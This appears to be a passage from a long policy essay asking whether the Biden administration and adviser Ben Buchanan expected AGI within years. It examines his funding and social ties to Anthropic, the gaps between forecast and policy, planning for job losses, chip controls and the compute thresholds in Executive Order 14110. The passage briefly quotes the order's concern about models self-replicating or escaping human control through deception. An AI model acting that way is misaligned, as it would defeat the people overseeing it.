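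AI Now offered a precedent from the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to make broad advances in AI, partly because officials feared that Japan would dominate the field. The program failed even by its own standards. The episode shows that an American government can convince itself of an AI forecast out of fear of a foreign rival, and China is an obvious parallel to Japan. But it isn't evidence that the same thing happened 40 years later, when the technology already had hundreds of millions of users.

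The group also cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025. In it, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against any suggestion that experts agreed with Klein. But the question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, and a researcher could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect someone to find what else was needed by 2029. The question also didn't cover AI that transforms the economy without being AGI.

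Some of the Biden White House's record counts against AI Now's argument. The 2023 executive order dealt with harms that AI was already doing, and when Trump repealed it, the American Civil Liberties Union called this a "grave mistake". *Exclusive / Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor, quotes the union praising the order's requirements for testing whether agencies' AI tools complied with civil rights law. The worries about police use of AI that Buchanan described to Klein were also about flawed systems that already existed.

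Other parts of the record support the criticism. In late 2025, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider asked Buchanan about chatbots that become people's friends and lovers. Buchanan replied that it was not morally complicated to say that AI should not help teenagers kill themselves, but that whether the federal government should be the one to stop it was a different question. He said "we didn't really go near any of that". His team had concentrated on national security risks such as biological weapons. But his reason concerned the proper role of the federal government, and he did not say that the approach of AGI had left no time for chatbots. AI Now is right about what the team left alone, but the explanation that AGI was the excuse is harder to support.

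### Who paid Buchanan

In the remark that Belshaw quotes, Klein answered the charge of lab hype by saying that the labs were not paying Buchanan. Later reporting doesn't contradict this for the day of the interview or for Buchanan's four years in government. But money can also reach a scholar indirectly, and in April 2026 the Washington Examiner described one such route, based on hiring documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

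Between 2019 and 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $97 million to CSET, the Georgetown center where Buchanan worked. This was almost all of the center's funding. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2021, around the time Buchanan and Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House, Moskovitz became a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

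One of Anthropic's early backers was also the main donor behind the center where Buchanan had worked before he became the president's AI adviser. Alongside this connection, the Examiner noted that Buchanan had helped design the chip controls and that Anthropic wrote to the new administration shortly after Trump took office, asking it to keep them.

The connection is real, but it falls far short of showing that Anthropic paid for a forecast. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so taxpayers paid for his White House work. The dates also count against the simplest version of the charge, that Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic gave Buchanan the idea. Buchanan had reached his view by the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, when he published an article in Foreign Affairs arguing that America should worry less about data and more about computing power.

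Open Philanthropy's grants are harder to dismiss because they began in 2019, while Buchanan's view was still forming. The Examiner itself cautioned that CSET's donors did not necessarily dictate anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. That is reassuring about Buchanan's honesty, but a foundation that pays for a whole research center still influences which scholars have the time, publications and contacts to become plausible candidates for a White House job. An equally honest scholar who thought AI was overrated might have found nobody to fund a center around that view.

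Senator Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had complained about such arrangements two years earlier. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), tech executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law under which Buchanan had joined, and Cruz asked the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and other agencies for information. In his letter to the foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he wrote that Biden's order would chill innovation and protect "powerful and established AI companies" through burdensome reporting rules. The Examiner quotes his warning that AI fellows might be making policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He mentioned Moskovitz by name.

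Cruz's complaint fits a fellow whose salary comes from an outside donor better than it fits Buchanan. Another problem with his theory about the reporting rules is that they may have required little work. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that one company's chief executive had estimated the burden at about one employee working for one day a year. If that is roughly right, the rules would hardly have kept a competitor out of the market. But the estimate itself came from a company, and the companies' influence on the government is what is in dispute.

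Buchanan replied to the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. This is a good answer to the suggestion that he took instructions from donors, but it doesn't address how donors help decide who becomes an expert.

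Buchanan's later work for Anthropic is a more direct tie. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, reported on 30 May 2025 that Buchanan was an adviser to the company and "has been working for Anthropic on safety and other issues". Anthropic declined to comment, but Buchanan has since confirmed the relationship, in a parenthesis in his Foreign Affairs essay with Collins and again on ChinaTalk, describing it as "some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies". Neither he nor Albergotti gave a start date or a fee. Klein's description of his guest therefore stopped being true within 87 days of their interview, and perhaps sooner. It isn't clear whether Buchanan and the company were already talking when the interview took place in March.

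He does not seem to have changed his views to suit the job. Albergotti's source said Buchanan was opposing the Trump administration's plan to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. In office he had been one of the main designers of the rule restricting such sales, so he was defending a position he already held. Companies often hire advisers because the advisers already agree with them. Still, anyone paid by Anthropic who comes to doubt its view of the future has a reason to keep quiet, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

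### The people around him

Payment is the easiest kind of dependence to look for, but it probably mattered less for Buchanan than the people he worked with. He told ChinaTalk that a small group had arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide the future of AI. The group he named included himself, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Collins, his later co-author. Chhabra was also his model for getting things done across government agencies.

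By May 2025 Anthropic had hired Chhabra and another Biden official, Elizabeth Kelly. Albergotti reported that officials at a recent White House meeting had complained about these appointments. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks officials who move into business, has since counted 98 former senior Biden staff who went to companies in the AI industry. Its list covers Meta and Amazon as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so many of the 98 may have jobs with little connection to AGI. The group also accepts that Trump's cuts may have forced some career officials out. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans, and the council of eleven former senators and officials it set up in August 2025 to advise it on national security was bipartisan (Anthropic 2025).

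These jobs came after the officials had formed their views on AI, so they can't explain how the group reached its view in 2021. The hope of such a job might have influenced them earlier. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, presents such hiring as one of the tools the industry uses to get weak regulation and large contracts. An official who hopes to work at a frontier lab has little reason to say publicly that its founders' expectations are unrealistic. Whether this affected any particular official is very hard to test. Buchanan's group spent two years pushing for controls that angered Nvidia, a far larger company than Anthropic, which is some evidence against such an influence, but Anthropic liked those controls.

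People can be influenced socially without being offered a job. Read quotes Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, as saying that people at parties had asked him twice in one month whether he was "feeling the AGI". According to Marcus, Buchanan himself talked in the Klein interview about how loosely people guarded AI secrets at San Francisco house parties. In a setting like that, one's clever friends think AGI is near. Social pressure can also discourage the belief. Roose complained of a "social penalty" for taking AGI seriously, and among academics or novelists he was probably right.

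Agreement within a close circle is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. Colleagues who became convinced after reading the same papers and arguing over them together are likely to have overlooked the same objections. Buchanan's group did have to argue its case to officials outside the circle, which was some protection, but those officials could approve the chip controls without sharing the forecast.

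### Where the evidence came from

The companies influenced Buchanan most through the evidence they produced. The scaling laws paper and GPT-3, which did much to convince him in 2020, both came from OpenAI. He told ChinaTalk that the paper was probably the strongest technical signal, and credited it to Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic.

Buchanan believed the paper that Anthropic's founders wrote, which also explains why he and the company later agreed about so much. This is a simpler explanation than a financial connection, which the Examiner's readers might suspect.

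Buchanan still relied on the companies while he was in government. They ran the safety tests whose results the government could demand, and officials could barely try the products. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for basically his whole time in the White House, AI tools of this kind were not available on government computers, including unclassified ones. Klein thought it "slightly damning" that the administration had not written its confidential memos with Claude. Marcus considered that remark the low point of the interview because of the security risk. His caution about memos is sensible, but officials who can't use a technology at work have to learn about it from demonstrations and other people's reports.

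Buchanan continued to rely on company sources after he left. When he explained in late 2025 why progress was not slowing, his main example was a result Google had published about its own system. His evidence on AI in hacking came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, though he disclosed his tie to Anthropic and said he had played no part in its paper. He and Collins cited a forecast by Anthropic and a remark by Amazon's chief executive to argue that America needs more electricity for AI. None of this is improper, because the companies publish most of what anyone knows about frontier models, and skeptics have to read the same documents to discuss them.

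Relying on company evidence is less risky when outsiders can check it. Anyone with an account could try a released model on their own problem, and Marcus built part of his case on other researchers' tests of OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek, which had no interest in raising American valuations, confirmed with its R1 model that training a model to reason step by step worked. Personal experience is also some check, though people can misjudge it. Klein was impressed that Deep Research took minutes to produce a report at least as good as the typical one his teams would take days to write. Read answered with a warning from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought people were being wowed by the authoritative look of such reports and underestimating how hard it is to check ten pages of claims.

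The government can also run its own tests. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest to see whether machines could compete at hacking, and Buchanan recalls that they were far worse than the best humans. In 2023 he pushed for a new contest with modern AI, which DARPA ran in 2024 and 2025. He told ChinaTalk that the government had learned a lot from it, and that the idea that machine learning can find flaws in software "probably" had some merit. These results didn't depend on a company's account of its own product, but they concerned only one skill, and most came too late to have shaped what the Biden White House expected.

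All of these checks test what AI can do now. They can't test a forecast for 2029, and nobody outside a company can test a founder's feeling that the next two models will be much better than the last two. The companies' interests can do the most harm in forecasts like these, because outsiders have so little evidence to correct them with.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Even if the critics are right that the White House's expectation began in the labs, it could still be true. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. For example, drug companies profit when people believe their drugs work, but some of those drugs do work.

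The origin of a belief does change how much weight a reader should give to someone's holding it. Bayes' rule shows how:

odds after hearing a prediction = odds before × (chance of hearing it if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially gives AGI by January 2029 a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an informed person is twice as likely to predict it if it is coming as if it is not. One such prediction doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or about 33 percent. Three people who reached that view separately would raise the odds to 8 to 4, or about 67 percent. If the second and third were only repeating the first, the probability would stay at 33 percent. A prediction that someone would have made whatever the facts were, because investors wanted to hear it, would leave the probability at 20 percent.

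Even in the last case, the reader's estimate doesn't fall below 20 percent, because worthless testimony gives no reason to change it. A critic could use the companies' enthusiasm as evidence against AGI only by showing that they promote AGI more when their research is going badly. Marcus came close to suggesting this when he set Klein's confidence beside the disappointing release of GPT-4.5, but he didn't show that the companies' predictions had become more emphatic as their results got worse.

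Buchanan was a partly independent witness. He could have read the scaling papers and found them unconvincing, and no one has shown that he would have lost income by saying so in 2020 or in March 2025. He also committed himself in print before ChatGPT's success made the view fashionable. Because he could have caught mistakes in the companies' reasoning, his agreement adds some weight to their view. But he was relying mostly on their own published work, so he could have missed whatever it left out.

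For Klein's listeners, hearing from former officials as well as his sources in the labs raised the odds of AGI within years only a little, much less than "the government knows" suggests. Anything Buchanan has said since Anthropic began to pay him raises them even less. A listener who prefers to ignore all of these people still has to explain the public results and Marcus's list of abilities that the models of early 2025 lacked.

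## Why did policy not match the forecast?

Some people who heard Buchanan thought his colleagues had not behaved like officials expecting AGI. They reasoned that anyone in power who expects AGI within a few years will take drastic action. The Biden government took none, so it either did not believe the forecast or believed it and failed to act.

The government's measures may not have been as mild as critics suggested, since they included chip controls that angered Nvidia. The critics also assumed, mostly without arguing for it, that a government that expected AGI soon would take drastic action. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption, which might be wrong for several ordinary reasons.

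### From small policies to weak belief

Klein put the mildest version to Buchanan directly, in an exchange that appears in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a thread on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI risk. Klein said policy conversations about AI frustrated him because they begin with perhaps the most transformative technology in history and then "things get a little hazy". As he understood Buchanan, the administration had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies only to share safety data. He also said everything was voluntary, which was slightly wrong, because the 2023 executive order required companies to share that data. He wondered whether the administration and critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen disagreed about policy or only about "the sentiment of the rhetoric".

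Klein suggested that people might not be thinking creatively enough, or that it might be too early. He did not accuse Buchanan of insincerity.

A much harsher commenter on *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* argued that officials who had grasped what the AI companies were promising would want to nationalize or ban the labs, and that a government still wondering what to do "hasn't a clue". The commenter was accusing officials of not understanding the forecast, rather than of lying about it. Officials could repeat a forecast without absorbing it, much as people can agree that they will die one day and still not write a will.

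The commenter was very skeptical of the companies' claims, but thought it unreasonable to give superintelligence by 2028 less than a 10 percent chance, and thought that was enough to justify decisive action. The commenter was holding the Biden team to a belief Buchanan never expressed to Klein, since he forecast something well short of superintelligence.

The most skeptical explanation came from a reader of Read's newsletter, a tech worker who sides with the Luddites. Klein had pressed Buchanan on why nobody seemed to have planned for the social disruption AGI would cause. The reader thought the obvious answer was that neither Buchanan nor his colleagues really believed it would happen. The reader added that a bold prediction never hurts, and compared this one to the promises of fully self-driving cars in 2016 and then 2019.

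This explanation is hard to accept for Buchanan, who had been arguing in print for the importance of computing power since 2020. It is more plausible for the officials around him, many of whom had never made the prediction.

### Buchanan's answers

Buchanan told Klein that the team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office and that the next team would have to deal with. This fits his forecast, in which the problem would become acute only after the election. He called the chip controls "a robustly good thing" that the government could do early to gain time. Institutions such as the AI Safety Institute were meant to help whoever came next, "whether it was us or someone else".

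But a foundation is useful only if the next team builds on it. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that administrations usually pass on much of their institutional knowledge, but the incoming one had chosen to break with its predecessor as much as it could. Buchanan's answer explains what the team was trying to do, but it does not show that the team chose measures likely to survive a hostile successor.

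Buchanan defended the lack of a larger program with his remark about intellectual humility and the missing "14-point plan". Marcus first took the remark as doubt about timing, while Klein took it as doubt about policy.

The longer excerpt on LessWrong comes close to confirming Klein's view that Buchanan's call for humility was about policy. When Marcus quoted the passage, he used an ellipsis in place of a sentence between the call for humility and the remark about drawing lines on a graph. In that sentence, Buchanan says that before taking "a policy action" a person needs to understand what they are doing and why. Buchanan was also talking about policy in a later remark that Marcus greeted with "Bravo!", when he declined to say with certainty "what the answer is going to be in 2027" on decisions the Trump team would face. Even after Klein's email, Marcus wanted people to apply the point about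 humility more broadly, which is sensible advice but his own rather than Buchanan's.

On Klein's reading, Buchanan was confident about the technology but unsure how the government should respond to it. His defense works only if a person can be sure about the technology without being sure about the response. Modest policy would be easier to explain if he had been unsure about timing, because the government would have been hedging on a forecast it half believed.

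### Being sure of the problem and not of the remedy

A simple rule for deciding whether to adopt a measure shows how this can happen:

adopt it if p × q × B > C

A measure is worth taking if pqB > C, where p is the chance that AGI arrives, q is the chance that the measure helps if it does, B is the harm the measure would then prevent, and C is its cost. In an invented example, a measure costs $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm if it worked. An official who is 80 percent sure of AGI and gives the measure an even chance of helping expects a benefit of $400 billion, and should go ahead. If the same official gives the measure only a 5 percent chance of helping, the expected benefit is $40 billion and the measure isn't worth it. A skeptic who gives AGI a 10 percent chance and the measure an even chance of helping expects a benefit of $50 billion, and also declines.

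If two officials both do nothing, an outside observer can't tell which one believes the forecast and which one doubts it. The critics took inaction as a sign that p was low, but a low q would also have led to inaction.

The LessWrong commenter would reply that B is far larger than a trillion dollars if AI might kill everyone or give the companies control of the country, so even a small chance of helping is enough to justify drastic measures. That would be right if drastic measures could not make things worse, but they could. Nationalizing the labs would put AGI under the control of whoever won the next presidential election, and a ban in the United States would not bind Chinese companies. When a mistake could be as bad as the disaster, there is a strong case for finding out what works before choosing.

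But that case also raises a problem for Buchanan. If officials believed the forecast and did not know what would help, they had every reason to spend heavily on finding out. They could have assigned a large staff to write a 14-point plan even though they did not yet have one. The better question is how hard the Biden team tried to improve its own understanding, and the critics have a stronger case there than on nationalization.

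Few people outside government had a plan for AGI. Ten days after the interview, Understanding AI published Timothy Lee's article *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. In its subtitle, the statement that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously is followed by the question "But what does that mean?" Klein had said in his introduction to the episode that the country was unprepared partly because "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare".

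On 7 March, three days after the episode came out, Klein recorded Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025). The economist Tyler Cowen asked him his own question, what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI, and suggested laying people off as an early step. Klein said the government first had to decide what it wanted AI to do, and gave drug development as an example. He expected AI to produce many more promising molecules within five to ten years. These would need testing, so he said the government should make it much easier to find rats, monkeys and human volunteers for trials.

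When Cowen pressed Klein on staffing, Klein said he would like "to see a little bit of what this AI looks like" before any mass firings to make room for it. He didn't want to fire people and hope that Sam Altman's vision of billion-dollar companies with almost no employees would work at the Social Security Administration in 2027. He admitted to being "squirrelly" and attributed it to his dislike of how Elon Musk was cutting the government at the time. More directly, he said it should be easier for managers to hire, fire and reorganize.

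Klein's position is close to Buchanan's. Both men favored steps that would be useful in many possible futures and wanted to see more before doing anything drastic. Klein's complaint that nobody could quite explain what to do still stands, and it applies to him as well.

Lee's title is a little too strong, however, because Cowen and the LessWrong commenter both had proposals. Cowen wanted to shrink the federal workforce, while the commenter was ready for the government to take over the AI companies. People who take the same forecast seriously can support policies with almost nothing in common, so believing the forecast isn't enough for an official to know which drastic step to take.

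Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, shows that believers do not always favor drastic action. Wiblin (2025), summarizing his September podcast interview with Ball, reported that Ball took the prospect of superintelligence seriously but did not want to bet on one vision of the future. Ball preferred "robust" measures that people were unlikely to regret, including ones that would also make today's products more reliable. But in May 2026 he joined Buchanan in complaining that Washington lacked urgency, which suggests that this kind of patience has a limit.

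### The price of each move

In *Import AI 410*, an April 2025 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the most sympathetic account of why officials do so little. He asked readers to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. The policymaker thinks about a land war in Europe over coffee and possible inflation over breakfast, then gets a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. After that, an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god is coming in two years and that everyone may die.

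The policymaker has to learn about AI from experts who contradict one another. Some call it hype, others call it a big deal that the government should leave alone, and others expect it to kill everybody. Then come the available moves, each of which is expensive in Clark's telling:

| Move | What it costs the policymaker |
| --- | --- |
| Export controls | A very large industry loses money and geopolitical tension rises |
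| A new body such as the AI Safety Institute | Scarce staff leave other work, or new money requires a political deal |
| Voluntary commitments from companies | The companies have more negotiators and better information, and success brings accusations of capture |
| A new law | It takes a large coalition, companies fight it or bend it, and opponents pick over the results for years |

The Biden White House made the first three of these moves. Clark's imagined policymaker makes all four, and so prevents or delays a catastrophe that most people have never heard of. The AI expert then says that the four moves were the minimum needed to buy time, and that the danger has since grown.

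If Clark is right, almost anything a government does will look tiny beside a forecast this large, even when officials believe it completely, so the gap that struck the critics is poor evidence of what they believed. Clark said he wasn't offering an excuse for policymakers, though he works for a company that they might regulate. The person at the breakfast table in his story has only just heard about AI and has a war to worry about. That resembles Jake Sullivan more than Buchanan, who had been convinced for years and whose job was to work on AI.

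### Law, timing and the election

Much of what critics wanted was also beyond the president's legal powers. The 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) is full of phrases such as "consistent with applicable law and available appropriations". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, is an independent agency, so Biden only "encouraged" it to consider using its powers over AI "as it deems appropriate". He told the Small Business Administration to set aside up to $2 million of existing prize money for AI training and similar help for small firms. A president acting alone can redirect money that Congress has provided and order officials to study a problem, but can't create a new benefit for everyone who loses a job to AI.

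This explains the order's caution well, but it explains the government's overall conduct less well, because officials who lack a power can ask Congress for it. Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, so a request might well have failed, and Clark's table shows the downsides of even a successful one. A White House convinced that AGI was a few years away might still have thought the attempt worthwhile.

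Officials also had reason to fear acting too early. Laws are hard to change, and the technology was changing quickly. Rules written in 2023 around training compute alone would have been poorly suited to the reasoning models that followed a year later. If AGI had failed to arrive, the officials who had pushed for the law would have imposed its burdens for nothing and lost the credibility they needed for the next warning. Klein had the same worry about firing people to make room for systems nobody had seen working.

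The November 2024 election may have held AI policy back. Buchanan didn't tell Klein that it had, but it is a reasonable guess, since the drawbacks of a drastic measure would have come before the vote and most of the benefits afterward. Yet the election was also a reason to hurry. Anyone who expected AGI in the next term and thought Biden's party might lose should have wanted protections that a new president couldn't cancel with a signature. Executive orders are the easiest to cancel, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI within days of taking office.

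### Economists with a milder forecast

Another LessWrong commenter objected to the phrase "the government knows", arguing that a government is too large and diffuse to know much more than a few headlines. Some teams may understand AI well while others wouldn't know where to start. Someone replied that a government does know about something once it gives it its full attention. AI had a lot of the White House's attention by 2024, but people working for the same president still made quite different assumptions about it.

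The clearest evidence comes from *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Biden's Council of Economic Advisers published in July 2024, when Buchanan was special adviser. The report described "vast uncertainty about how AI technology will develop" and compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. To measure which jobs AI might affect, the economists started with 41 kinds of work activity in a Labor Department database. Following earlier research, they treated 16 as highly exposed to AI, based on what AI could do then and what people expected it to do.

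An AGI in Buchanan's sense could do almost all the mental work on that list, and many of the other 25 activities are not physical. So the White House's main public study of AI and jobs modeled a much weaker technology than its AI adviser says he expected.

This might mean that the economists disagreed with Buchanan, or that nobody had told them what he thought. They may also have doubted the standard method but used it because other economists could check the results. Buchanan was guarded in public that summer too. Whatever the reason, the expectation of AGI had not become a planning assumption in the part of the White House where it would have mattered most to ordinary workers. This is stronger evidence that "the government" never believed the forecast than that Buchanan didn't.

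### What planning for job losses would have cost

Job losses are a good test because a government could prepare for them without knowing when AGI would arrive. Biden's order called for two reports within 180 days. The Council of Economic Advisers was to report on AI's effects on the labor market. The Labor Department was to examine whether existing programs, including unemployment insurance, could support workers displaced by AI, according to the text reprinted in HackerNoon's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Support Workers Affected by AI*.

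The economists delivered their first findings in March 2024. Axios' *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* (2024) reported that about 10 percent of American workers were in jobs highly vulnerable to AI, and that people in lower-paid and less skilled jobs were the most likely to suffer.

In their July study, the economists counted workers as vulnerable if AI-exposed activities were important to their jobs but only had to be done at a fairly simple level. A clerk who copies figures into forms and an actuary who builds models from them might both be exposed, but only the clerk would be vulnerable, because replacing the actuary outright would be harder and more expensive. Vulnerable occupations were already growing more slowly than exposed occupations with more demanding work, though the economists could not tell how much of this was due to AI and how much to older computer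 technology. They hoped that identifying vulnerable workers in advance would help the government direct aid to them, and cited their earlier suggestions about adapting safety-net programs and considering more help for workers.

The cheapest next step would have been better data. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a later bill, would have the Labor Department study better ways to collect data and forecast AI's effect on the workforce. It also addresses expanding researchers' access to individual records held by the Census Bureau and other agencies. Better data would require some spending on staff and surveys and create some risk to privacy, but the country would benefit even if AI progress stopped.

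Actual help for workers costs more, but much of the money is spent only if people lose their jobs. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* lists proposals including an overhaul of unemployment insurance, money to help people relocate, and wage insurance, which Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if their new job pays less.

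The United States has about 160 million workers, so the economists' 10 percent is about 16 million people. Suppose that one in ten of them, or 1.6 million, loses a $50,000 job and finds another at $40,000, and that the government covers half the difference for two years. Each worker would receive $10,000, and the program would cost about $16 billion. If AI displaces nobody, the program would cost almost nothing beyond administration.

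If AGI arrived and all 16 million lost their jobs and couldn't find new ones, wage insurance would pay them nothing, because they would have no new wage to top up. Supporting each of them with $20,000 a year would cost $320 billion annually. Measures that seem safe under uncertainty tend to be safe because they suit milder futures. An official who sincerely expected AGI would have to admit that these measures don't cover the case that worried him most.

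Conditional payments handle disagreement about AGI better. Free Systems' 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* starts from the premise that nobody yet knows whether AGI will lead to job loss. It proposes binding AI companies in advance to share profits and compensate workers, but only if measured unemployment reaches a certain level. People who disagree completely about AGI could accept such a law, since skeptics would expect it never to take effect.

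Congress would still have to pass the measure, and the companies would likely object. Someone would also have to choose the trigger, and unemployment alone would be unreliable because it also rises in ordinary recessions. The difficulty of choosing a trigger is another reason to have paid for the data first.

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a research group that focuses on workers' pay, recommends stronger social insurance, easier union organizing and low unemployment as the best "AI policy". It thinks panic about AI distracts from employers' excessive power, so it would want these policies with or without advanced AI. That makes them attractive under uncertainty, but their existing opponents would still oppose them. A president can't get a larger unemployment benefit through Congress just by pointing out that it would also help if AGI arrived.

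On job losses, it is fairer to criticize the government for failing to act than for not believing the forecast. Better data and a trigger law would have cost little by federal standards, and neither required knowing when AGI would arrive. Biden used his power to order studies, but most of the measures they pointed toward needed Congress.

People with more freedom than the Biden team have not gone much further in proposing policy. In July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates and leading economists and AI researchers, signed a call to prepare for an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. The signatories had no election to win and had seen 16 months of progress since Klein's interview, but Platformer noted that their statement contained no specific request. Erik Brynjolfsson,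 one of the organizers, named better data as one of his highest priorities.

Detailed plans now exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for a widely read scenario about AI in the late 2020s, described one, "AI 2040: Plan A", on a Lawfare podcast. It goes year by year and avoids the problem Clark described by assuming that the government does what the plan recommends.

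## What the government's record shows

Buchanan expected very capable AI within years, and several of his colleagues agreed. It is harder to settle whether "the government" expected it. A LessWrong commenter thought a government was too large and diffuse to know such a thing, and did not accept that giving AI its full attention would be enough. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, the commenter noted that Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*, watched the heroes closely but never guessed that they meant to destroy his ring. Officials can likewise pay close attention to AI and misjudge the most important thing about it.

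Governments hold official expectations about some things. The White House publishes an inflation forecast with each budget and uses it to estimate spending, even if some of its own economists disagree with it. If the Biden administration had expected AGI in this sense, the president or a cabinet secretary would have signed a document with a rough date in it, and other departments would have planned around that date. Official texts that never mention AGI would be weaker evidence if they contained steps that make little sense unless the officials who wrote them expected it.

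### Chip controls and company promises

The chip controls came first. The Commerce Department announced them in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots did not prompt them. The controls, which the department tightened a year later, make it illegal for a company to sell the listed chips to China without a license.

The widest version of the chip rules took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. According to the technology news site BTW Media, this "diffusion rule" extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world, with separate routes for different countries and data centers. It also restricted exports of the weights of certain closed models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The chip rules specify products, places and licenses, but no year for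 AGI.

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce a set of promises. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to develop watermarks or something similar for AI-generated content, to publish their systems' limitations, and to study bias and privacy. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains no penalties, deadlines or forecast. A government worried only about the chatbots of 2023 would have asked for most of the same things.

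Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the promises were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules. The White House announced at the same time that it would pursue bipartisan legislation, but Congress had passed no such law when Biden left office.

### The 2023 order

Three months later, Biden made part of this compulsory through Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order gives instructions to agencies, but Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to require the companies to report on the most powerful models they were building or planning.

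Companies had to tell the government who held a model's weights, how they protected the weights and the training process, and how the model had done in safety tests. Until the government wrote guidance for such tests, they had to hand over the results of any they had run on four dangers:

- helping people outside governments to make biological weapons
- finding and exploiting flaws in software
- influencing real or virtual events
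- self-replication, in which a model copies itself

In that early period, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

Biden's executive order gives no date for AGI. Its many deadlines are for officials to finish documents. Its clearest statement about future AI is an instruction to the Energy Department to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. This committed the department to expect progress soon, but didn't specify how much.

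Biden's October 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. As far as anyone knew, no product then on sale posed a serious danger of escaping human control, so that part of the definition was about systems that companies had yet to build.

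### How large 10^26 operations is

Officials needed a way to decide who had to report before anyone knew what a new model could do, and they chose training compute. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second. Dividing one threshold by the other gives a sense of scale:

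10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the smallest cluster that owners had to report would take 29 days to train a model that reached the threshold.

GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that OpenAI trained it with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch estimates that Google used about half the threshold to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced that December.

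Officials wrote the rule for models that did not yet exist, but they set the threshold only about one year's growth beyond GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and five times GPT-4's compute is 1.05 × 10^26 operations. Anyone who expected scaling to continue through 2024 could have picked the threshold without having any view about AGI.

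Models took a little longer than that to reach the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above it. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Trump had revoked the order in January, so by these estimates no company released a model above the general threshold while the order was in force. But the duty covered planned training as well as finished models, and a run as large as Grok-3's takes months, so xAI had probably begun the training under Biden's rules.

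Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. Such a small model might help someone design a pathogen even if it couldn't draft a contract. The lower threshold suggests that officials worried about particular dangers at least as much as about general intelligence.

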